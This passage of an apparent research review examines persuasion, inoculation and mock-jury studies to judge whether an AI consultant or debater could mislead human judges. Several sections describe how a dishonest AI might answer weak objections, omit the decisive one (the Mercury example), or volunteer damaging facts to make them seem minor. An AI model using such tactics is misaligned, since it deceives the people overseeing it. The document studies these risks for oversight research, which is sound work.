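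O'Keefe published a larger meta-analysis in 1999, and *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* gives its main figures. In 42 studies that compared refutational with one-sided messages, the average correlation between getting the refutational version and being persuaded was 0.08. In 65 studies that compared nonrefutational with one-sided messages, the average correlation was −0.05, so mentioning objections without answering them made messages less persuasive. Advertisements are an exception. Those that admit a drawback tend to gain credibility and don't become less persuasive, perhaps because people expect advertisers to offer only praise.

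*Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021), a much wider review, includes the same 107 studies, with 20,111 participants, as one entry. Their average correlation is −0.002 because the gain from refuting objections and the loss from merely mentioning them nearly cancel out, so the average alone doesn't show that raising objections makes a difference.

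Later research did not confirm the wartime findings about education and initial opinion. Allen's results did not fit the prediction that the best kind of message depends on whether the audience already favours the position. O'Keefe's 1999 analysis also did not find that initial position or education consistently mattered. These results give no reason to think that better-educated judges would be immune to preemptive rebuttal, although being well educated is different from knowing the subject.

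### How large the effect is

If readers either accept or reject a claim, and half of them accept it overall, a correlation of 0.08 means a difference of 8 percentage points. 54% of those who read the refutational version accept the claim, compared with 46% of those who read the one-sided version. Most studies instead measure attitudes on a scale, and the difference in the share of people who end up above the midpoint is then about 6 points. The effect is similar in size to the 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues found for tactics such as jargon and length, although their judges had to choose between two sides.

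Results vary a lot around the average. O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated prediction intervals, which show where the result of a new, similar study should fall 95% of the time. For two-sided against one-sided messages, the interval runs from −0.277 to 0.273, so either kind of message could plausibly come out ahead by 27 points in a new experiment.

That interval covers both refutational and nonrefutational messages. The range for refutational messages alone should be narrower, but probably not by much, because the gap between the two averages accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. If the rest is similar for both kinds of message, the effect in a new refutational study could fall anywhere from about −0.16 to 0.32. This rough calculation suggests that refuting objections will quite often fail to help and will sometimes hurt.

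Other ways of improving a message are similarly unreliable. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 of them, such as telling a story or making a threat stronger, across 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. The average effect of a typical technique was a correlation of 0.10. For 28 of the 30, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values. Accounting for one or two features of the message or audience barely narrowed these intervals, though O'Keefe and Hoeken acknowledge that researchers may not have tried the right features yet.

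The figures measure the difference between two versions of a message, so they can be near zero even when both versions are very persuasive. In the wartime study, both programmes changed many estimates and neither did better overall. Similarly, an AI consultant might mislead many judges with preemptive rebuttals and nearly as many without them.

Because the average effect is small, it is also hard to detect. O'Keefe and Hoeken note that an experiment needs 780 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, while the studies they reviewed had a median of 161. By the same calculation, a correlation of 0.08 requires about 1,200. They also warn that published averages may be too high if studies with small effects were less likely to be published. An experiment on preemptive rebuttal with a hundred human judges could easily miss an effect of the usual size.

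### Why refuting objections might persuade

One explanation is that raising objections makes a speaker look honest, and people are more easily persuaded by sources they trust. Hovland and Weiss gave Yale students identical articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. For an article on atomic submarines, the sources were the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Over four topics, the net share of cases in which students moved toward the article's position was 23% with a trusted source and 7% with a distrusted one, although they learned about as many facts from each. The advantage had disappeared four weeks later, but a judge of an AI argument usually decides straight away, when trust in the speaker matters most.

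There is some evidence that answering objections earns this kind of trust. According to *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (2026), earlier research found that refutational messages increase credibility as well as persuasiveness. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era* (2026) describes research in which two-sided corrections worked especially well on people with strong false beliefs, partly because they appreciated the source acknowledging their view.

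But looking honest can't be the whole explanation. A speaker who admits an objection and leaves it unanswered looks at least as honest as one who refutes it, yet outside advertising, leaving the objection unanswered makes the message less persuasive. Speakers also seem to lose credit for fairness easily. In the wartime experiment, 54% of soldiers said the two-sided programme did a good job of giving the facts, against 61% for the one-sided programme. In a pretest a month earlier, when possible Soviet help was less in the news, soldiers had thought the two-sided programme more complete.

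Another explanation is that refutation stops listeners from arguing back. Cohen reports that the wartime researchers expected soldiers who heard a one-sided talk to distrust it, rehearse their own position and look for new ways to support that position. A speaker who answers their objections gives them less to rehearse. Consistent with this, advertising research finds that people have fewer negative thoughts after two-sided advertisements. But refutation should then help most with opponents, who have the most counterarguments, and this pattern appeared roughly in the wartime figures but not in the later meta-analyses.

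This explanation matters for consultancy because if hearing three answers makes a judge less likely to think of a fourth objection, preemptive rebuttal could do harm even when every answer is correct. Attitude scores can't show whether this happens. An experimenter would have to ask judges to list their remaining doubts and check whether the decisive objection is among them.

The simplest explanation is that a refutation gives people another reason to agree. It usually also makes the message longer, by four minutes in the wartime programme. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, persuasion had an average correlation of 0.225 with adding evidence and 0.19 with using stronger arguments, but only 0.08 with refuting objections. An effect that small could come entirely from the added content. Researchers could test this by replacing the refutations with supporting arguments of equal length and quality.

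If better reasons explain the effect, careful readers should respond more to good refutations and less to poor ones. *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* describes many experiments in which people who thought harder about a message became more sensitive to the quality of its arguments. Researchers often made people think harder by choosing a topic that affected them personally, and paying judges for correct answers might do the same. Thinking harder should help judges with bad answers to objections, but it would help less with an omission like the Mercury consultant's.

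### From readers to judges

Participants in these studies typically received one message from one speaker and heard no reply. This setup resembles consultancy in which the judge asks no questions, so the results apply better to consultancy than to debate.

The effect of preemptive rebuttal on judge accuracy still depends on which consultants use it and which answers it helps. If it makes judges 8 percentage points more likely to accept an answer, and only the half of consultants who defend wrong answers use it, accuracy falls by 4 points. If it works by giving good reasons, accuracy could rise instead.

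The message experiments can't tell us which of these would happen, because researchers seldom varied whether the claim was true. Many studied policies or products, where there may be no agreed answer. The early experiments on forecasts did have answers, but that doesn't help much. After the wartime study, Lumsdaine and Janis tested one-sided and two-sided arguments that the Soviet Union would be unable to make atomic bombs for many years. It tested one in 1949. Both experiments therefore argued for something false, and neither had a matching message that argued for the truth. (Lumsdaine and Janis were mainly interested in whether a two-sided message helps people resist a later attack.)

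A judge also has to give a verdict, and a slight change in attitude affects the verdict only if the judge is close to undecided. The estimate of 6 points assumed that half of readers accept the claim. If 90% already accept it, the same change in attitude moves only about 3% of readers from rejecting the claim to accepting it. On the other hand, the researchers chose objections to test a kind of message. A system trained to win could choose the objections that best suited its case, and might gain more than the average effect in these studies.

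Debate includes an opponent, but few persuasion studies do. In *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, participants watched exchanges between other speakers, much as a debate judge does. The experiments concerned how faithfully a speaker restates an opponent's view, and the paper leaves the effect of also refuting that view to future research. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* examined how advocates should respond to a science denier, but those advocates were answering an argument that had already been made.

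We can therefore still only guess what happens when a debater answers objections early and the opponent then names the one it skipped. One hint is that the soldiers who were counting on Soviet help judged the two-sided programme less complete than the one-sided programme, although both left out the same fact. Those soldiers happened to know what was missing. In a debate, the opponent can tell every judge, so a selective rebuttal may be riskier for a debater than for a consultant.

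## Experiments on refuting an argument before the audience meets it

An early rebuttal may persuade a judge immediately, and it may also weaken the opponent's version of the objection before the judge hears it. Psychologists call the second effect inoculation. Their experiments present a strong opposing message later, which most studies of two-sided messages do not. Refuting an argument in advance helps people resist it, but it is less certain that this also helps them resist arguments the speaker never mentioned. That second question matters more for a judge who hears selective rebuttals.

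### How inoculation works in theory

William McGuire, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, took the idea from vaccination in the early 1960s. A weakened virus prompts the body to build defences against the real one, and he thought a weakened argument might do the same for a belief. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, illustrate the usual steps with a message that discourages teenagers from smoking:

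1. The message warns the teenagers that their friends will challenge their dislike of smoking. This creates what the theory calls threat, the realisation that a belief they hold is vulnerable.
2. It raises an argument the friends might use, such as "Smoking isn't really bad for you".
3. It refutes that argument by explaining the harm.
4. When the friends later make the argument in earnest, the teenagers have both a motive to resist it and something to say.

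The explicit warning is optional, because hearing an objection can be enough to show people that their belief is open to attack. Compton and van der Linden (2026), in *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, suggest that people need to feel enough threat to start defending their position, but that more threat beyond that point doesn't necessarily produce more resistance.

A debater who writes "You may object that..." and then answers the objection carries out the second and third steps, and arguably the first. If inoculation works on judges, the opponent's reply will persuade them less. The main difference is that inoculation theory originally concerned beliefs people already held, whereas a judge may have no view until the first speaker supplies one. Researchers have since also tried inoculation on people who are neutral or who disagree.

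### McGuire's first experiment

McGuire wanted to study beliefs that people had never heard challenged, so he chose what he called cultural truisms, such as "Everyone should brush his teeth after every meal if at all possible". According to *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), more than three-quarters of the students McGuire tested agreed completely with truisms like this, marking the top of a 15-point scale.

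In the first experiment, published in 1961, McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis gave students one of two defences for a truism. A supportive defence gave arguments for it, and a refutational defence raised arguments against it and refuted them. Two days later, the students read a strong attack on the truism. Without a defence, the attack reduced average belief from 12.62 to 6.64. With a supportive defence, belief fell to 7.39, which was not significantly better than with no defence. With a refutational defence, it stayed a little above 10, so about 60% of the drop was prevented.

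The supportive defence had looked better before the attack, when it raised average belief to 14.34. A judge's confidence just after reading an argument may therefore be a poor guide to how well that confidence will survive a reply.

Some students read refutations that the researchers had written. Others got a one-sentence objection and a blank space to refute it themselves. Researchers call these passive and active inoculation. A judge reading an AI system's rebuttals is in the passive position. Passive inoculation works, although Alshakhsi, Al‐Thani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological inoculation against problematic social media use among adolescents*, note that studies disagree about which kind works better.

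Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, using only the passive version. The students read essays defending two truisms, that antibiotics have been very important to mankind and that investing in education matters. Two to seven days later, they read essays attacking both. Refutational essays again protected beliefs better than supportive essays or no essay. The result therefore looks solid for people who start out nearly certain. However, Fransen and colleagues excluded 188 people who scored below 10 on either truism, and they might well have excluded a typical judge of an AI debate for the same reason.

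### Arguments the speaker never mentioned

The refutations in the first experiment dealt with the same arguments that the attack later used. Papageorgis and McGuire then tested whether refuting some arguments would also protect people against others. According to Vinson, the attack came one week after the defence. It reduced scores for undefended beliefs from 13.23 to 5.73. Among students who had read refutations of different arguments, the score after the attack was 8.70, and refutations of the same arguments did not protect beliefs significantly better.

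The students also rated how credible the attacking arguments were. The average was about 54 out of 70 without a defence and about 46 after either kind of refutation. Seeing some objections refuted apparently made the other objections seem weaker too. If judges react the same way, the Mercury consultant's answers about size and cold nights could make a later point about the atmosphere of Venus seem less credible.

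In a debate, the reply may come within minutes rather than a week later. McGuire's *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, also from 1961, describes an experiment in which 168 students read the defence and the attack in a single session. They thought they were taking a test of analytical thinking and underlined the main point of each paragraph.

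McGuire wrote two sets of objections for each truism. Against yearly visits to the doctor, for instance, one set argued that they would swamp medical facilities and interfere with specialisation. The other argued that they would encourage hypochondria and lead people to put off seeing a doctor until their next check-up. A student could see one set refuted and then read an attack based on either set. These are the average beliefs when the defence came first:

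| Defence | Attack used the refuted arguments | Attack used other arguments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.94 | 9.94 |
| Supporting arguments only | (not applicable) | 10.54 |
| Refutations only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Supporting arguments and refutations | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Students who read neither a defence nor an attack averaged 12.44. Refutations alone therefore gave almost complete protection against the arguments they covered, and none against the others. Adding supporting arguments prevented about half of the damage from arguments the refutations had not covered.

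McGuire's explanation was that refutations show people their belief is vulnerable, which makes them want reasons to hold it. They can find some in a few days, but if the attack comes immediately, they have reasons ready only if someone has just supplied them. Vinson reports another experiment, from 1964, with no delay before the attack. Refuting the arguments used in the attack reduced its effect by 60%, and refuting different arguments reduced it by 30%. But the attack was weak, and neither kind of refutation was significantly better than no defence.

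The Mercury passage combines a supporting argument with several refutations, so the last row of the table is the closest match. The result in that row is worrying for debate because it suggests that a selective rebuttal can weaken an objection it leaves out. The comparison is rough, though, because the students in that row read two defensive messages instead of one, and some of the extra protection might come from the extra reading.

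McGuire also swapped the two sets of objections between students, so on average the refuted arguments were no weaker than the ones left out. That was good experimental design, but he did not test what a dishonest debater would do, which is to refute the weak objections and omit the decisive one. One good fact might overcome a resistance that was enough to weaken the effect of an essay about hypochondria.

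### Whether the protection is general

In 2010, Banas and Rains combined 54 tests of inoculation in a meta-analysis. Inoculation worked better than supportive messages or no message, and it protected people as well when the later attack used different arguments from the ones refuted as when it used the same ones. They found no significant increase in resistance when people felt more threat or were more involved in the issue. Protection was also about as strong when the attack came immediately as after a moderate delay, which doesn't fit McGuire's idea that people need time to find reasons to defend their view.

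Preemptive rebuttal worked equally well whether the audience later met the objections it had refuted or different ones. This is the best evidence that it can weaken objections it doesn't mention. Compton and colleagues call this effect "umbrella protection" and point out that the writer doesn't have to anticipate every objection. That helps an advocate who wants to hide an objection as much as it helps a health campaign.

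The average calls for caution. Fransen and colleagues point out that the meta-analysis contains none of McGuire's experiments, because he reported too few statistics. It therefore leaves out the experiment in which refutations alone gave no protection against new arguments. Alshakhsi and colleagues describe the findings as mixed, with some studies favouring refutations of the same arguments the audience later meets and others favouring refutations of different ones.

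Compton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wong and Harrison in which 212 female students read messages about vaccines. A message defending vaccination in general helped them resist attacks on the safety of the HPV vaccine, but not attacks on how well it worked. A debater who answers objections to one aspect of a case in advance may get little protection against objections to another.

Predicting the wrong attack can backfire. Compton and van der Linden describe a study in which some people were warned about a sarcastic message and then read a literal attack. The warning made them less resistant to the attack. In another study, a message that warned people about late-night comedians' jokes about a political candidate, and refuted some of them, sometimes reduced support for the candidate. Perhaps people had not thought the jokes worth worrying about until someone warned them.

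A debater therefore takes a risk by describing an opponent's case before the opponent has made it. If the description leads the judge to expect a silly argument and the judge then hears a serious one, the judge may decide that the first speaker was wrong about other things too. The sarcasm study is weak evidence for this, since it concerned the style of an attack rather than its content.

### Answering before or after

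If preemptive rebuttal is dangerous mainly because it comes first, it should work better than the same answer given later. McGuire tested this by giving some students the attack before the defence. The order made almost no difference, although he had expected the later defence to work better. When the defence refuted the same arguments that the attack used, average belief was 12.16 if the defence came before the attack and 12.31 if it came after.

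McGuire cautioned that an order effect might need longer gaps to appear. *Vaccination against misinformation* (Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment by Tay and colleagues in which refuting false claims about fair trade after the audience met them worked better than refuting them beforehand. Other studies have found the opposite.

These results suggest that a debater can often wait for an objection and answer it without losing much, and that an opponent who speaks second can still undo much of the damage from a preemptive rebuttal. Consultancy is harder to assess because no attack follows, so inoculation can only affect the judge's own doubts, which none of these experiments measured.

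Even a clear correction often fails to undo the effect of false information. Buczel and colleagues review experiments in which people read a story, such as one about a warehouse fire, and later learn that one detail was false. Many still use the detail to explain what happened, even though they remember the correction. One explanation is that removing the detail leaves a gap in the story, and people prefer a complete but false account to an incomplete one. Giving them an alternative cause can help. An opponent in the Mercury debate might therefore do better by explaining why Venus is hotter, instead of only showing that the case for Mercury fails.

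### Defending false beliefs

McGuire's messages did not have to be true to work. Afterwards, he stressed to the students that he had prepared the messages "strictly for propaganda purposes", without necessarily considering the evidence. Fransen and colleagues likewise told their participants that the messages were not based on the truth.

At least one of McGuire's truisms was poor advice. It held that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early, which doctors no longer recommend. He defended it with the same kind of refutations he used for the truism about brushing one's teeth. Because he averaged the results for all four truisms, we can't tell from his figures whether this weaker belief was harder to protect than the others.

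So a refutation can protect a belief without being accurate. Truth may still matter, because the best arguments against a false belief are sound, and sound arguments may be harder to resist. The early experiments did not compare how well refutations protect true and false beliefs.

Modern researchers usually try to protect people against falsehoods, so they rarely ask whether an inoculation would work just as well against the truth. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* comes closer than most studies to testing this. Participants judged true and false statements, some supporting climate action and others favouring delay. An inoculation built around accuracy made people slightly better (by 0.11 standard deviations) at identifying false statements that favoured delay, and no worse at recognising true ones. People can therefore learn to resist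 one side's false claims without rejecting its true ones. However, the researchers wrote their inoculation to improve accuracy, whereas a debater rewarded for winning would write a different one.

Banas and Miller (2013) tested whether people can be inoculated against inoculation, using a film that promoted conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001. The film was less persuasive to people who first read an inoculation message that refuted its claims or criticised its logic. The message protected people less well when they were warned about it before reading it.

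If a warning can weaken an inoculation, an opponent or the organisers of an AI debate could tell judges that speakers sometimes answer easy objections to distract from hard ones. But in Banas and Miller's experiment, the inoculation was accurate and the film was not, so the warning left people more open to a false account. A general warning could likewise lead judges to discount an honest debater's fair answer to the strongest objection. Telling judges which objection is missing avoids this problem, but requires someone to know what that objection is.

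### Better judgement or more distrust

Recent inoculations mostly teach people to recognise manipulation in general instead of refuting particular claims. In *Bad News*, a browser game, players produce fake news and learn its usual techniques, such as emotional language and conspiracy theories. Training judges this way might help them resist misleading rebuttals, provided it makes them better at telling good arguments from bad ones and doesn't just make them suspicious of everything.

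Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, used signal detection theory to separate discrimination from response bias. In this theory, each news item gives a reader some impression of truth, and the reader calls the item true if that impression passes a cut-off. Discrimination is how far apart the impressions given by true and fake items are. Response bias is the reader's general tendency to answer "true" or "fake". A reader who raises the cut-off becomes more suspicious but no better at telling true items from fake ones.

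The table below applies the theory to an invented reader. In all three rows, the average true item seems 1.5 standard deviations truer to the reader than the average fake one, and only the cut-off changes.

| Reader | True items called true | Fake items called true | Correct answers if half the items are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 93% | 50% | 72% |
| More suspicious | 84% | 31% | 77% |
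| Very suspicious | 50% | 7% | 72% |

From the first row to the second, belief in fake items falls by 19 points and belief in true ones by 9. The cut-off alone produced this difference, which could be mistaken for a gain in discrimination. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham argue that earlier researchers made this mistake by comparing average ratings.

A reanalysis of five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, covered 13 sets of before-and-after results, eight from people who played one of the games and five from control groups, who played Tetris or did nothing. The ability to tell real news from fake improved by 0.17 standard deviations among the players and 0.09 in the control groups, a difference that could easily be chance. The tendency to answer "fake" rose by 0.57 among the players and 0.16 in the control groups, a statistically significant difference. The reanalysis concluded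 that the games mostly made people more suspicious of all news.

Their title claims more than these figures support. The estimated benefit for discrimination, or telling true from fake, was 0.08, and its reported uncertainty implies a range from about −0.2 to 0.4, so the games could have made people slightly worse at this or usefully better.

Inoculation researchers have since replied with much more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, applied the same theory to 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that games and videos both improved discrimination. The psychologist Tom Stafford, who discusses the dispute in *Helping people spot misinformation*, quotes their further conclusion that inoculation does this "without inducing response bias". One member of the team, Sander van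 der Linden, helped to create *Bad News*, so another group should check the result. But the larger analysis is the better evidence on discrimination, and a modest real improvement now seems more likely than none.

An earlier meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023), reached a similar conclusion. It combined 42 studies and found that inoculation reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and increased that of real information by 0.20. It deserves less weight because Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) raised serious doubts about its methods in *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. The original authors published a correction that year to clarify their methods.

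General distrust would matter less in a debate than in consultancy. A debate judge has to choose between two answers, so doubting both speakers equally doesn't change the choice. In consultancy, distrust leads the judge to reject more answers, both right and wrong. As the example of the invented reader shows, this can still raise accuracy if the judge began by trusting too much, but can lower it if the judge becomes too suspicious.

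### Training people to notice a technique

Recent trials suggest that the benefits depend on the training and on what people have to do afterwards. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports 13 surveys on videos about three techniques: scapegoating, taking things out of context and discrediting opponents. The 50-second videos made people better at distinguishing manipulative posts from ordinary ones. The 20-second versions mostly did not, although they did help people name the technique. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) inoculated people against dubious experts on climate change and genetically modified food. Participants then clicked on fewer unreliable headlines, but they did not click on more of the reliable ones.

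People may also fail to use what they have learned unless prompted. Good evidence shows that inoculated people can recognise a manipulation technique when a researcher asks about it directly. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, examined whether inoculated people would also notice emotional manipulation unprompted while using a feed, and found limited benefits. Judges of AI arguments might therefore need a direct question when they decide, such as "Which objection has this speaker not answered?"

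Even that question would be hard to answer for selective rebuttal. A short video can show people how to spot scapegoating and emotional language because these appear in the text, but an omitted objection, such as the atmosphere of Venus, does not.

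## Mock-trial experiments on volunteered bad news and one-sided evidence

A trial resembles an AI debate in that two advocates argue for opposite verdicts and lay people hear both and choose. Psychologists imitate trials by giving volunteers, called mock jurors, a transcript or recording of a case and asking for a verdict. Several of these experiments concern stealing thunder, the lawyers' term for disclosing damaging facts about one's own side before the opponent does. The tactic often reduces the damage, but it has failed when jurors listened carefully and when the opponent pointed out the tactic to them. Other experiments show that people who hear one side of a case lean towards it even when they know they haven't heard the other.

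### Getting the bad news in first

*The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) reports two experiments. In the first, 257 college students read or heard one of three versions of an assault trial. The defendant had earlier convictions for the same crime. In one version nobody mentioned them, in another the prosecutor brought them up, and in the third the defence lawyer brought them up before the prosecutor did. Students were most inclined to think the defendant guilty when the prosecutor brought up the convictions, less inclined when the defence lawyer did so first, and least inclined when nobody mentioned them.

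In *Playing with Fire* (2008), the legal scholar Kathryn Stanchi points out a flaw in this comparison. When the defence lawyer volunteered the convictions, he also argued that they had no bearing on guilt, and the trial judge repeated the point in the instructions. When the prosecutor revealed them, nobody answered. Stanchi observes that this shows answering an attack is better than ignoring it, which few lawyers would doubt, but not that answering early is better than answering late.

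The second experiment made a fairer comparison. It used 148 students and a civil case about a shipyard worker who died of lung cancer after exposure to asbestos. The plaintiff's expert relied on medical records to testify that asbestos had caused the cancer, but he had said in an earlier trial that using records this way was not scientifically valid. Whether he or the defence raised this, he gave the same rather weak answer, that an expert could testify for either side on such a controversial issue.

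| How the expert's earlier testimony came out | Verdicts for the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| Nobody mentioned it | 58% |
| The defence raised it and the expert answered | 43% |
| The expert raised it and answered | 65% |

Going first therefore gave an advantage of 22 percentage points. If the three groups were about equal in size, the true difference could plausibly be from 3 to 41 points. The 7-point lead over saying nothing could easily be due to chance.

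McGuire found almost no difference between refuting an argument early and refuting it late. The mock-trial result may differ because the damaging fact concerned the expert's own record, and volunteering it could have made him look honest. Students rated him as more credible when he raised it himself, and Williams and colleagues' analysis suggested that this credibility changed the verdicts. A debater might gain less by being first to raise an objection to the claim that Mercury is the hottest planet, because that objection has nothing to do with the debater's record.

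The students' opinions on whether asbestos caused the cancer did not differ significantly between the versions. A negligence verdict depends on more than causation, so jurors can move towards a party without changing their minds about the cause. Judges in AI debates usually have to answer a factual question, which is another reason to expect a smaller effect there.

### When an admission needs no excuse

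In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) tested whether a speaker who volunteers a damaging fact also has to explain it away. Their mock jurors read about a driver charged with homicide after a head-on collision killed the other driver. The damaging fact was that he had been drinking at a party beforehand. In one version, the prosecutor got him to admit this in cross-examination. In another, he admitted it earlier, when questioned by his own lawyer, and added that he had not drunk enough to make driving unsafe. In a third, he admitted it early but offered no excuse.

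The bare admission led to significantly fewer guilty verdicts than waiting for the prosecutor to raise the bad news. Adding the excuse seemed to weaken the benefit, and verdicts in that version did not differ significantly from those when the defense waited. Dolnik and colleagues acknowledged that jurors may have found this particular excuse self-serving, so a better one might have helped.

Stanchi sees a conflict between these results and the wider persuasion research, in which mentioning an objection without refuting it makes a message less persuasive. Different comparison groups explain most of the conflict. The persuasion studies compare such a message with one whose audience never hears the objection, and jurors who never heard about the drinking were also the least likely to convict. Volunteering bad news helps compared with letting the opponent reveal it. A consultant has no opponent,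 so one defending a false answer would usually do better to keep quiet, but a debater who expects the point to come up has a reason to mention it.

A further experiment with the same case tested two explanations. The first was that a fact loses force when jurors hear it a second time, but whether the prosecutor repeated the admission made no significant difference. The second was that jurors wonder why anyone would volunteer something harmful and conclude that it can't be very harmful. Jurors did rate the evidence as weaker and less damaging when the defendant had volunteered it. But as Dolnik and colleagues acknowledged, the jurors may have reached the verdict first and adjusted their view of the evidence to fit.

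If the second explanation is right, an AI consultant could mislead a judge by volunteering a fact that hurts its case. Suppose the Mercury consultant mentions in passing that Venus has a much denser atmosphere. A judge who reasons as these jurors seem to have done would assume that the atmosphere matters little, because the consultant would be unlikely to mention it otherwise.

### Telling jurors about the tactic

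In one version of the trial, the prosecutor accused the driver of trying to manipulate the jury by being the first to reveal the drinking. The benefit of volunteering it disappeared, and guilty verdicts did not differ significantly from those in the version where the prosecutor revealed the drinking himself.

This is encouraging for debate because the prosecutor needed no special knowledge and only had to notice who had spoken first. But that also makes it just as easy for a dishonest debater to make the accusation against an honest one. In this case, the driver had told the truth about something the jurors needed to know.

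The accusation also concerned a fact jurors already knew, so they only had to give it more weight. Such an accusation would help less against a selective rebuttal, which leaves out the decisive fact.

### Careful and experienced listeners

Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006), in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, varied how well jurors could follow a criminal trial in which the damaging fact was the defendant's record. Stanchi describes the set-up. Some jurors heard a quieter, faster recording with more complex language, had to assess the sound quality as they listened, and believed they were only helping to test the materials. Others heard a clear recording and were told to give the case their full attention because their answers mattered.

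Volunteering the record reduced guilty verdicts only among jurors who had trouble following. They seem to have used the defendant's apparent honesty as a shortcut. The tactic did not help with attentive jurors, who returned guilty verdicts somewhat more often when the defence used it. The researchers suggested that these jurors either overcorrected for a suspected distraction or resented an attempt to manipulate them.

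Many judges in AI debates will have something in common with each group. They may be paid to get the answer right and so have a reason to concentrate, but the subject may be too difficult for them however hard they try. Because the experiment varied motivation and difficulty together, we can't tell which made jurors vulnerable. If it was difficulty, paying judges more will not help much.

The evidence on attention is also mixed. In the master's thesis *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, Kotowski (2004) mentions an earlier study in which the tactic worked better on people who were not mentally busy. Kotowski's own experiment gave 180 students three short scenarios, one of them legal, and asked them to rate how persuasive the person who volunteered bad news was, on a scale from 1 to 100. In the legal scenario, the averages for all six versions lay between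 42 and 49, with no significant differences, and adding a refutation to the admission made no difference either. But the tactic had almost no damage to repair, because the average was 48 when nobody mentioned the damaging fact and 46 when someone else revealed it. Some students also complained about the 25-page booklet, which may have weakened the experiment.

Experience might protect people from stealing thunder even though attention doesn't. In a Hebrew article, Weimann-Saks (2013) gave a version of the drink-driving case to 25 retired judges and 103 other retirees. The other retirees felt much warmer towards the driver when he volunteered the drinking, at 7.0 against 4.7 on a ten-point measure. The retired judges' warmth did not differ significantly, and Weimann-Saks concludes that familiarity with the tactic makes people immune to it. But only 12 or 13 judges read each version, so the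 experiment could easily have missed an effect. The other retirees' warmth also did not carry over to their ratings of guilt or the sentences they chose, so there was little effect for experience to prevent.

Trained readers seem to notice a poor rebuttal. Stanchi describes a study by James Stratman, who recorded court clerks thinking aloud as they read the briefs in a mining company's appeal. The clerks dismissed about 70% of the supporting cases that the lawyers cited. The company's lawyer answered two unhelpful precedents by pointing out that they concerned a different right, but never explained why the difference mattered. Stratman blamed the lawyers' one-sidedness. Stanchi instead blames the ineffective rebuttal, which seems the better reading. This was a single case, though, and a layperson without the clerks' knowledge of the law might not have noticed the missing explanation.

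### Rebuttal in an opening statement

Most of these experiments concern a fact that a speaker would prefer to hide. An experiment by Douglas Rice and Ellen Leggett, published in 1993, comes closer to preemptive rebuttal because the lawyer answers an argument that the other side is about to make. They wanted to test the advice of two American trial lawyers, Robert Klonoff and Paul Colby, who held that lawyers should almost never be the first to raise a weakness in their own case. The reasoning is that jurors expect lawyers to present the best case they can, so they will treat any weakness a lawyer admits as important.

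Stanchi describes an experiment in which mock jurors watched opening statements in a lawsuit over a car that had overturned and killed its driver. His family blamed the manufacturer, and the defence blamed his drinking. For one group, the family's lawyer did not mention alcohol. For the other, she warned that the defence would bring it up, and replied that the driver was not known as a drinker and that his blood alcohol was within the legal limit. Both groups then heard the same defence statement.

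Jurors who had heard the early rebuttal were more likely to discount the argument about drinking. They rated the family's lawyer as more honest and effective, and the defence lawyer as less honest, less clear and more nervous, although he had given exactly the same speech. Inoculation researchers mostly measure the effect on the opposing argument, but here the rebuttal also lowered jurors' opinion of the opposing speaker. This matters in a debate because the judge has to decide which speaker to believe.

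Klonoff and Colby objected that the lawyer who kept quiet never got to answer the attack later, and Stanchi agrees that this makes the comparison unfair. Real opponents take turns, but the experiment had no version in which the family's lawyer heard the defence first and then gave the same reply. The rebuttal was also a fair answer to a strong objection, since it gave facts against the defence's main argument. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the lawyer would have gained as much by answering a trivial point and leaving out the drinking.

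*The Influence of Jurors' Perceptions of Attorneys and Their Performance on Verdict* (2011) describes a 1940 study by Weld and Danzig in which jurors made up their minds early, and later testimony mainly changed how certain they were. It also describes a 1981 study by Pyszczynski and Wrightsman in which a long opening statement by the prosecutor pushed mock jurors towards a guilty verdict. A debater who answers objections at length in the first speech may benefit in the same way, simply by setting out the case early.

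A companion experiment by Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (1981), *Opening Statements in a Jury Trial*, concerned lawyers who promise more than the evidence can show. Jurors can check such a promise against the evidence presented later, and the other side can point out the gap. The Mercury consultant's statement that "None of these objections changes the fact" is also a kind of promise, but in consultancy nothing that comes later will show the judge that it was empty.

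Jurors' early impressions do not fully determine the verdict. *Juror Reactions to Attorneys at Trial* (Diamond, Casper and colleagues, 1996) examined some trial lawyers' claim that opening statements convince 80 to 90% of jurors. In this unusually realistic study, 1,925 people on jury service in Illinois watched filmed trials lasting over an hour. The study concluded that lawyers contribute to the outcome but do not determine it alone. In 94 recorded deliberations, jurors mentioned the lawyers about four times per case, and only 6 or 7% of those remarks concerned a lawyer's personal qualities. However, a lawyer's argument can influence jurors who never mention the lawyer.

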